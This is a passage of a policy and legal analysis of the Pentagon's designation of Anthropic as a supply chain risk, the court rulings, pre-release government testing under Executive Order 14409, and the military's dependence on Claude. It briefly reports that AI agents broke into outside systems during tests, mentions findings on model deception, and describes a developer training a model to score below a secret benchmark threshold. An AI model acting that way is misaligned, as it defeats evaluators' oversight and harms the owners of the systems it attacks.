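The department objected above all to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do. Voters can remove a president, Congress can ban a practice or refuse to fund it, and courts can hear challenges to it, but none of them chose Amodei. Under a contract for all lawful uses, the department is still bound by the constitution, federal statutes and the law of war. If surveillance law has fallen behind the technology, the department's supporters can argue that Congress should change it, rather than a supplier writing its own version into a sales contract.

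This is a good argument, but "veto" overstates what Anthropic asked for. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic did not want to supply its product for two purposes, but the department remained free to pursue both with another company's product. A supplier's refusal is a veto only if nobody else can do the job, and Hegseth himself said the department had many other vendors.

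The department's more practical fear was that Claude would refuse at a critical moment. Judge Katsas, who wrote the September ruling, thought the department had reason to worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He reasoned that Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contractual limits by training them into the model. The crew of an air-defence battery has seconds to act and can't rephrase a question or try another supplier. Even a very small chance of refusal could be a sensible reason to keep Claude out of such a system, although there is little evidence that Claude Gov would refuse in this way.

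The department also cited the operation that an Anthropic executive had questioned. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles Anthropic put into the record identify it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Judge Lin stressed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation. But the appeals court, according to MeriTalk, said that a dispute over whether the contract allowed the operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. Amodei's assurance resolves the doubt about that operation, but an official could still reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would object to a later one.

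Michael gave another reason on television on 20 November. He said that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, and that a supply chain full of weapons makers can't rely on a product with those terms. But RedState reports that Anthropic has allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development. Michael may have been thinking of the stricter terms for commercial customers, including many contractors. If so, the two sides could fix much of this problem by extending the military terms to contractors.

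The government's lawyers also argued that ordinary purchasing powers were not enough because the department doesn't buy all of its software directly. If a subcontractor builds Claude into a targeting program, cancelling the department's own contract with Anthropic won't remove it. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. The concern is still reasonable, but it justifies banning Claude from work for the department much better than it justifies banning the radar firm from using Claude for its invoices.

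If other vendors are available, the department has a good reason to end the contract and buy elsewhere. But a designation then looks less necessary, because a department that can switch suppliers doesn't need to label the old one a danger. Switching may have been harder than Hegseth implied. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

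### The August ruling

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, for three main reasons.

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for them. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the speech. It argued that it would have made the same designation if Anthropic had refused the contract terms silently. Lin did not believe this, because the two bans had been in place for two years while the department gave Anthropic clearances and praise. Nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. Trump and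 Hegseth had also attacked the company's ideology in the announcements.

The government later weakened its own position by claiming that Anthropic might poison a future model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the measures. A developer has less reason to give in to an ultimatum if it thinks the state will still distrust it, and may still penalise it, afterwards.

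Lin also found that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before losing certain interests. Anthropic had lost its reputation and its right to compete for federal work without a chance to see the reasons or respond. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier that the company Hesai deserved notice before the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company. A hearing would have let Anthropic correct the memorandum's main mistake, which was about Anthropic's access to deployed models.

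Finally, Lin found that section 3252 did not cover the case. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. She read this as covering covert attacks, not a company arguing openly over a contract. Hegseth had also skipped important steps. He was supposed to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his six letters to congressional committees contained no such explanation. The under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment. Instead, Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

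Anthropic lost on one point, its claim that the president had no power to give federal agencies such an order. Lin also said the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. Under her ruling, the state can still end a developer's contract for refusing its terms, as long as it imposes no further penalty.

### The September ruling

The challenge to the FASCSA designation went straight to the D.C. Circuit, as that statute requires. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. They acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" with little precedent, according to the law firm Jones Walker. On 25 September Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

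The main disagreement was about the word "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something hostile because of the words around it. The majority gave it a neutral meaning, close to "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, whatever the company's motives. RedState reports that Katsas considered such manipulation a "certainty", not merely a risk.

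Henderson thought Congress passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Her concern seems justified, because every manufacturer controls its product's design. A company that sells trucks with speed limiters to the army, for example, has decided how they operate and denied the driver a function. The majority's reading leaves some protection, since the secretary must still show a national security risk and find that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the court asked only whether his conclusions were reasonable and, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

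The two rulings on the statutes are compatible because section 3252 requires an adversary and FASCSA does not. Steptoe notes that the appeals court also did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The rulings on the constitution are harder to reconcile. The majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found no link between the two. In its view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential.

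The courts differed partly because they were judging different measures. Lin had to explain a boycott that covered invoices and housing agencies, which makes little sense as a response to a contract dispute and much more as a punishment. The D.C. Circuit was judging only an exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which is roughly what a dissatisfied customer might do. Both could therefore be right about the measures before them. But the same officials took all of these measures within five days, so it is hard to believe that they were punishing Anthropic's speech on Friday but were concerned only with the contract by Tuesday.

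The courts also took different views of due process. Lin wanted notice before the penalty, while the majority was satisfied that the department had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then let it respond. The department reconsidered the designation but reaffirmed it on 3 June (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026). A hearing after the decision protects a developer less than one before it, because officials who have publicly called a company a danger will find it embarrassing to change their minds, and customers may leave in the meantime.

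After both rulings, the radar firm can use Claude for its invoices but not for its work on the navy's radar. This boundary is unclear in places. Steptoe points out that the department has not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The department has also suggested that contractors cannot use Anthropic's products on certain systems even for work unrelated to a government contract, which may go further than FASCSA allows. A cautious contractor will probably drop Claude from more of its business than the law requires.

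If the September ruling lets a department exclude a supplier for refusing a term the department considers essential, a future secretary could decide that delivery of a developer's model weights is essential. The secretary would still need to identify a supply chain risk, and refusing to hand over the weights doesn't in itself change how a product works. But a developer that hosts its own model can switch it off, which would deny a function far more directly than anything Anthropic could do to a deployed Claude Gov. The department could therefore argue that hosted access is the risk and that a delivered copy would remove it. Delivery might not satisfy the department for long, however, since Anthropic had delivered its models and the majority still upheld the exclusion because of how the company trains them.

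### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling on the supply chain label, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic also said that Hegseth had bypassed the law's notice and response protections, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the majority had ignored direct evidence of retaliation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower set of threats.

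Former national security officials, including the former CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request on 20 October. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's global lead in AI, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). Their view shows that people who have run security agencies disagree about whether a supplier's limits make the country less safe, but it doesn't settle what the statute means.

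The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, also supports the department, and filed a brief on 10 November against a rehearing. Thayer (2026), a member of its staff, had already criticised the California decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer agreed with Lin that the words "national security" can't end judicial review, but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. On 18 November the government told the court that the case raised no legal questions broad enough to need the full court, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the panel's remark in April about novel and difficult questions.

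By 20 November the court had announced no decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most rehearing requests, so a developer planning for 2027 should probably assume the ruling may stand.

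### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide what the act covers. Under the act's main power, the president can require a company to accept an order he considers necessary for national defence and to fill it before other customers' orders. The department routinely uses this power when it orders parts and equipment. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order.

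The department already had Claude, though, and wanted it without two of the contract's clauses. It is unclear whether a priority order can override a seller's terms. The government could argue that a power to make companies accept orders would be worth little if they could attach conditions that defeated an order's purpose. Anthropic could point to the Commerce Department's regulations, which let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The government might reply that this phrase covers prices and delivery dates, not what a buyer does with the product. It could also rewrite the regulations. If the government won, the department would need no new software, because Anthropic's usage policy was only a contractual limit.

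If the government ordered model weights, its lawyers could argue that they count either as a product or as "technical information" ancillary to a product's use, since the act covers both. This argument would be stronger against a developer that already delivers copies to customers than against one that sells only hosted access, because the regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. The act's history also helps the developer. The original version had a separate part that let the government requisition property, which Congress allowed to expire in 1953. The government would hardly have needed that part if it could get any property it wanted by placing an order. Its best answer is that it would pay for the copy and leave the developer with its own, so it would not be requisitioning anything.

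The government would probably find it harder to make a developer retrain a model. There is some precedent for ordering a company to make something new. In March 2020 Trump used the act to direct General Motors to make ventilators for Covid patients, which it had never done before. But the company was already preparing to make them with a specialist manufacturer, so nobody tested what would happen if it refused. A developer could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what a model will and won't say. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when a judge ordered it under a different law to write software to help the FBI get into an attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way in and dropped the case, so the courts never settled whether the government can force a company to write code it objects to.

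Source code and the training recipe are even further from an ordinary order, since developers don't normally sell them. The act does let the government collect information. President Biden used this power in October 2023 to make developers report on the training of their most powerful models and on how they protected the weights, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Demanding the files needed to repeat a model's training would stretch the power a long way, since a report only describes the training.

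Even a successful order might not get the department what it wants. The priority power excludes employment contracts, so the government can't use it to make an engineer stay at Anthropic and retrain Claude. Lin thought the threat to use the act was inconsistent with the designation, because the act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger. The government could reply that a supplier can be both, like the only factory that makes a vital part and keeps threatening to close. But if its lawyers feared a poisoned model, forcing the company to train a new one against its will would be unlikely to make the department safer.

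## How voluntary testing access becomes hard to refuse

The US government can get access to a new model without using the Defense Production Act by asking the developer to let officials test it before release. Several of the largest developers have agreed. There are good reasons for this testing, and it requires much less access than handing over a permanent copy. But a developer that refuses will still have to deal with the same government over contracts and exports, so it may not feel free to say no.

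### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Anthropic announced the same day that it was expanding access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a way of examining such models early (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

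The process starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls giving an intelligence agency the lead in evaluating commercial AI a significant choice.

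A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered by the order. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to protect critical infrastructure. For example, if a model can find flaws in software that hospitals use, a few weeks' warning lets the software's maker repair some of them before criminals can use the model to find them. Mondaq points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners.

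The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the period ends when the trusted partners get the model. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March. The government tests it through March, banks and power companies use it in April, and everyone else gets it in May. If the developer leads open models by about four months, as Epoch AI's estimate suggests, the wait uses up half of that lead. Earlier drafts of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days.

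The order says access will be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but leaves the details to a separate framework. It also says it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A developer that wants to be able to sue over a leak therefore needs its own signed agreement before it provides the model.

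Under another clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Officials keep the powers they already have, however, because the order's general provisions expressly preserve the existing legal authority of every department. The Department of Commerce could therefore still use its power over exports, and it did so ten days later.

### What "access" could mean

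The order does not define "access." It could mean sending questions to a model on the developer's servers, using a version with fewer safeguards, or receiving the weights.

Some developers have accepted government testing since August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Department of Commerce. The office added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reported that CAISI had by then carried out about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Officials did not say which models they had tested.

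Ordinary queries are often not enough for this work. If a model refuses to write attack software, a tester can't tell whether it is unable to or has only learned to decline. Someone who gets around the refusals, or steals the weights and retrains them, will be able to use whatever ability the model has. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given the American and British government testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with scores from the filters around the model. A version without safeguards is the most harmful one to leak, but the developer can provide it over a network and switch it off when the tests end.

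The classified benchmark makes hosted testing harder. If the NSA sends its secret questions to a commercial server, the developer can read them in its logs. The developer could then learn which attacks worry the agency, or train its next model to score below the threshold. The agency therefore has a sensible reason to want the model on a classified network, and the simplest way to put it there is to deliver the weights. A developer could instead install the model there itself and keep control of the servers, as OpenAI says it does with its safeguards for the Department of Defense, but the two sides would have to agree on this in advance.

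People briefed on the framework told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models under review would be "stored in high-security environments", with detailed logs of who used them. "Stored" could mean that the government receives a file, or that the developer keeps the model in a locked-down part of its own data centre. This is the most important ambiguity in the scheme for the developer, because if it handed over a copy, it could not easily check after 30 days that the government had deleted every backup.

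Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. Later tests are more useful because a model can change a lot in its last weeks of training. The government would also see the product the developer is about to sell.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Department of Commerce used export controls to bar "any foreign national" from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that the ban removed the models from public access altogether, including for Americans. The likely reason is that an online service can't determine a customer's nationality from an email address and payment card, so the safest way to obey is to shut everyone out. The shutdown lasted 18 days, so access probably returned around the end of June.

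In Tech Policy Press' interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos, a security expert, explained that Anthropic had released Fable to the public but had never released Mythos. A small firm in Ohio that had built Fable into its product would have had to switch to an older model or a rival's, as would a firm in Lyon. The phrase "any foreign national" also makes no exception for allies' officials. Taken literally, it covers a British government tester checking whether the model is safe and a French engineer on Anthropic's staff in California.

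The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the government acted because of security fears. Stamos thought the fears were exaggerated. He accepted that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and very good at writing working attacks, but said its lead over other models was significant on some tests and small on others. He also thought the available tests were not very good. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

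An eighteen-day restriction could mean either that Anthropic quickly reduced a real danger or that officials quietly corrected an overreaction. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business news service Yicai that five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting on the framework to question the basis for the restriction. The reason may matter less to a foreign government that uses American models than how suddenly its access can end.

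### Why critics call it a licensing system

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the government now decides in practice what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. His main evidence is the sequence of events. The government promised no licensing in its June order, but within two weeks the Department of Commerce had forced two models off the market. On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited launch at the government's request instead of the open launch it had planned. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

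Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, had reached the same conclusion by the end of June. He wrote that people had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, and that its treatment of OpenAI answered the question. The Foundation for American Innovation used the phrase "de facto involuntary licensing". It is much friendlier to the administration's general approach to technology than the Center for American Progress, so their agreement makes it less likely that the complaint is merely partisan.

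Still, the comparison with a licence isn't exact. Where the law requires a licence, selling without one is an offence, and the applicant can usually read the rules and appeal against a refusal. OpenAI would apparently have broken no licensing law by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, and the government would have had to find some other power to stop it, as it did with Anthropic. The developer therefore has more legal freedom than a licence applicant, but it may be worse off in practice because it can't look up the standard, count on a deadline or challenge a refusal that nobody has formally issued. Conner's argument also rests on two companies in a single summer, and OpenAI may have thought the request for a limited launch was reasonable.

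The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, but the White House decided not to publish it. An official told Axios that being unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

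Leaks have answered a few of these questions. Axios reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. That sounds broader than the order, which refers only to cyber capabilities. The framework excludes open models and reportedly places no restrictions on them after release. A developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, but any government or criminal could then keep a permanent copy. Few leading developers are likely to give away their best product to avoid a review, but the exemption still means that the framework doesn't cover the models that can't be recalled after release.

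The public text doesn't specify whether the government must delete what it receives, whether officials may use the model's answers to train another system, or what happens if the developer and the reviewers disagree about a risk. The unpublished framework may settle these questions. There is a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark's threshold secret, since a hostile state could use it to learn which abilities worry the NSA most. A clause on deleting files would probably reveal much less. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official, objected in Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

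Conner also worries about who might become a trusted partner. Without public rules, he writes, an administration could give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's release while approving a release from a competitor the president's family had invested in. Both cases are hypothetical, but they show why the choice of partners needs public criteria even if the choice of test questions doesn't.

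### How the pressure builds

A government can make a voluntary scheme hard to refuse without threatening anyone. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $5 million a day, and joining the scheme would delay the launch by 30 days, at a cost of $150 million. If the developer refuses, the government might respond with a shutdown that costs it $600 million, including the loss of customers who leave for good. Refusing has the lower expected cost if the developer puts the chance of a shutdown below 25%. In May it might have put the chance at 5%. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, it might put it at 30%, which makes joining cheaper. If the government's response would also cost the developer a defence contract worth $150 million in profit, the break-even chance falls to 20%.

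The example assumes that joining protects the developer, which is doubtful. Anthropic had agreed to government testing in 2024 and still received the export order. So cooperating with testers may reduce the risk of a penalty, but it doesn't remove it.

Testing is harder to keep separate from penalties when the same parts of the government are responsible for both. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also controls exports. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which buys AI models and has designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Under the framework, Anthropic would give the NSA its unreleased models even though the department excludes Anthropic from its supply chain. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* warns that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. Ropes & Gray expects that the review periods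 and partner tiers could become something similar.

Competitors' participation adds ordinary commercial pressure. If four of five leading developers let the government test their models, a hospital choosing between them may wonder what the fifth is hiding. The fifth may have refused only because it disliked the terms, but the terms are secret, so the hospital can't tell. As more companies join, refusing looks worse, and even a developer with a good objection may drop it. This pressure isn't undue influence when customers draw their own conclusions from public facts. It becomes more troubling if officials encourage customers to be suspicious, or hint that a company's export approvals depend on its attitude to testing.

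After May, Meta was the most prominent American developer outside the CAISI agreements, and in June it came under pressure to join. It had some reason to hesitate, since it belongs to a group of companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, that promotes open models and opposes restricting models too early. Meta attended the White House meeting on the framework on 4 August and later signed a separate White House accord on AI safety. Neither amounts to a testing agreement with CAISI, and it is unclear whether Meta has made one. Its conduct fits the idea that large companies find it hard to avoid such schemes altogether, but it doesn't show that pressure secured access to any particular model.

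The accord has become more demanding since Meta signed it. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures may be sensible, but they show that a company can't judge a voluntary scheme only by its first version. The terms can become stricter after it signs, and leaving then would attract much more attention than never joining.

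Smaller companies, by contrast, may miss out on testing. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that firms outside the briefing would not volunteer because they know too little about the terms. Axios expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out regardless. If buyers start to treat government review as a mark of quality, these companies will lack that mark even though they never refused a review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had.

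高 reports a similar judgement by Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who called the arrangement a "soft compliance" system. In her view, a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model poses a national security risk. That is probably too strong for a company with money and good lawyers, since a California judge struck down much of the campaign against Anthropic, although a lawsuit can easily outlast a model's lead over its competitors.

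### Written powers in the EU and agreements in the UK

The EU AI Act explicitly gives the European Commission the kind of power that the US order disclaims. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies with the act, or when the Commission is investigating risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which some trade treaties restrict governments from demanding. The clause doesn't mention weights, but "technical means" is broad enough that the Commission could try to include them.

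A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $14 billion, the maximum would be $420 million. Under the act's timetable, the Commission could start imposing these fines in August 2026.

In return, the developer gets published rules. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the Commission may first hold a structured discussion with the developer about the developer's own testing. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. They may ask only for what is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data when they no longer need it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. Theft would still be possible, and the developer would still have to trust the Commission's computers.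 But the developer could find out before delivery whether the Commission was allowed to keep a copy, which it can't learn from the public text of the American scheme.

The Commission also has less reason than the US Department of Defense to want the model for itself, because it has no army and the act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its power comes from the size of the European market. A developer that found a request intolerable could in principle stop selling there, while leaving the United States would be much harder for Anthropic.

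Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 and part of the government's technology department, has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on agreements with developers. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should test models before release, but by the following April several had still not given the institute early access, according to press reports. Developers could evidently refuse without much harm to themselves, at least for a time. The institute has since tested many leading models, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and has published some of the results. It offers developers skilled testers and a reputation for independence, and its findings can embarrass a company, but it can't take a product offline worldwide.

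Besides testing models, the British government has signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using AI in public services. US policy may be the institute's greater problem. If the American framework stops developers from showing unreleased models to foreign governments, or if the US government repeats the June order, British testers could lose access that the developers were willing to give.

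### The case for testing

A developer has reasons to describe its product as safe, and its customers can't easily check. The developer chooses which tests to run, which version to test and which results to publish. Even an honest team may overlook a fault that would delay a launch its employer has already announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on faith in institutions. Chris Fall, the director of CAISI, makes a similar argument for independently measuring AI's effects on national security.

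Events over the summer strengthened this argument. 高 reports that shortly before the August meeting at the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. The British institute also published findings about deception and autonomous attacks by leading models. If developers can lose control of a model during their own tests, outsiders have good reason to want to see those tests.

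A government can also test for things that no private auditor can. It knows about weaknesses in military networks that it can't describe to a company, and it can compare a model's work with its agencies' secret attack tools. A private firm could find out that a model writes good attack software, but only someone with that classified knowledge could say whether the software would work against a particular air-traffic system or weapons programme.

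These arguments justify giving testers deep access, but not a permanent copy, and they are weaker if nobody outside learns the result. A secret test with an unpublished standard gives a hospital little reassurance, because the hospital can see only that the model eventually went on sale. The public also needs to be able to judge the testers, especially if experts such as Stamos are right that today's tests are poor.

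The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan wrote with a Republican colleague, would move oversight of the most advanced models to a civilian-led federal framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. The bill had not become law by the beginning of December, so developers were still deciding whether to open their models to testing under terms that most of them had learned about only in a private meeting, if at all.

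## How a state comes to depend on a developer, and what influence follows

A government that can force a model offline may still find it hard to work without one. When the US Department of Defense decided to stop using Claude, its analysts already relied on software built around the model, and removing it took more than seven months. Fear of such dependence is one of the main reasons governments ask for code. Dependence also gives developers chances to influence defence policy, though the evidence that these chances exist is much stronger than the evidence of how companies have used them.

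### How one supplier becomes hard to replace

Dependence on a model often begins with staff habits. People learn how to phrase requests for it and which of its answers they need to check. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US official who won't look at a team's work unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn. Most of that skill would carry over to a rival's model, but people still resent having to start again. A contractor told StratNews Global that DOD's career IT staff hated the removal of Claude because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

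A model is harder to replace when other software is connected to it. Much of the department's use of Claude went through Maven Smart System, the contractor Palantir's platform for organising satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the model itself is simple, but the magazine considered reworking everything built around it the hard part. For example, an analyst might spend weeks adjusting an agent that reads 5,000 field reports and puts the names and dates into a table. A new model may write the dates in a different order or leave out uncertain names, so somebody has to rewrite the instructions and check the table again.

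Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that developers faced losing the many agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the switch away from Claude because they were still using it to create new workflows, which made the eventual switch more expensive.

The replacement also needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. One contractor told StratNews Global that recertifying systems could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated 12 to 18 months, according to Circlo. Staff also need retraining, and work slows in the meantime. Circlo reports that some people went back to analysing data by hand in Excel.

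All of this makes leaving more expensive. In the earlier bargaining example, the state could fall back on a rival's model worth $60 million a year. If leaving costs the state $20 million in rebuilding, approvals and lost work, the rival's model is worth only $40 million in the first year. The developer's price then rises from $25 million to $35 million, and the costliest usage limit the state would accept rises from $30 million to $50 million. A locked-in state therefore pays more and has to accept more conditions, even if the developer never meant to trap it.

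### What it took to leave Claude

In early 2026, of the models from the department's four original suppliers, only Claude was used in its classified work. An official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Anthropic needed the department much less, since eight of the ten biggest American companies used Claude, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

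In March, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other models (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The removal order's 180-day deadline passed around the beginning of September. On 10 September Michael, the department's negotiator, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved, including all the Maven work, which had moved "months ago".

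Several people gave the BBC a different account. They said that the department was still using Claude at the end of September, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was still embedded in Maven, according to a BBC report republished as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped, and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* carries the same statement. Both accounts could be partly right if the main Maven work had moved while some teams kept their old tools. Michael had an interest in making the exit look smooth, and the BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, who may have known about only some of the department's work. On either account, the department missed its own deadline by about a month.

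The department therefore needed a little over seven months to replace Claude, which is a long time during a war but much less than Saunders had predicted. It is less clear what the department lost in the switch. Michael said the change had "been great", and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March, a contractor had told StratNews Global that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. The models had changed by September, so these reports don't necessarily conflict.

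The department also kept using Claude while it installed new models, and Anthropic couldn't have stopped it. Hegseth announced the break one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. If Anthropic had hosted the model on its own servers and switched it off that evening, the department would have discovered how much it depended on Claude in far more dangerous circumstances. Anthropic offered to help with the handover instead, but a defence ministry can't count on every supplier to do the same.

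Dependence also varies a lot within the department. An office whose staff only type questions into a chat window could change supplier in an afternoon. Another official told Vincent that they get as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems, because the department's GenAI.mil platform can't connect to an inbox or let them build agents.

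### Britain and the F-35's software

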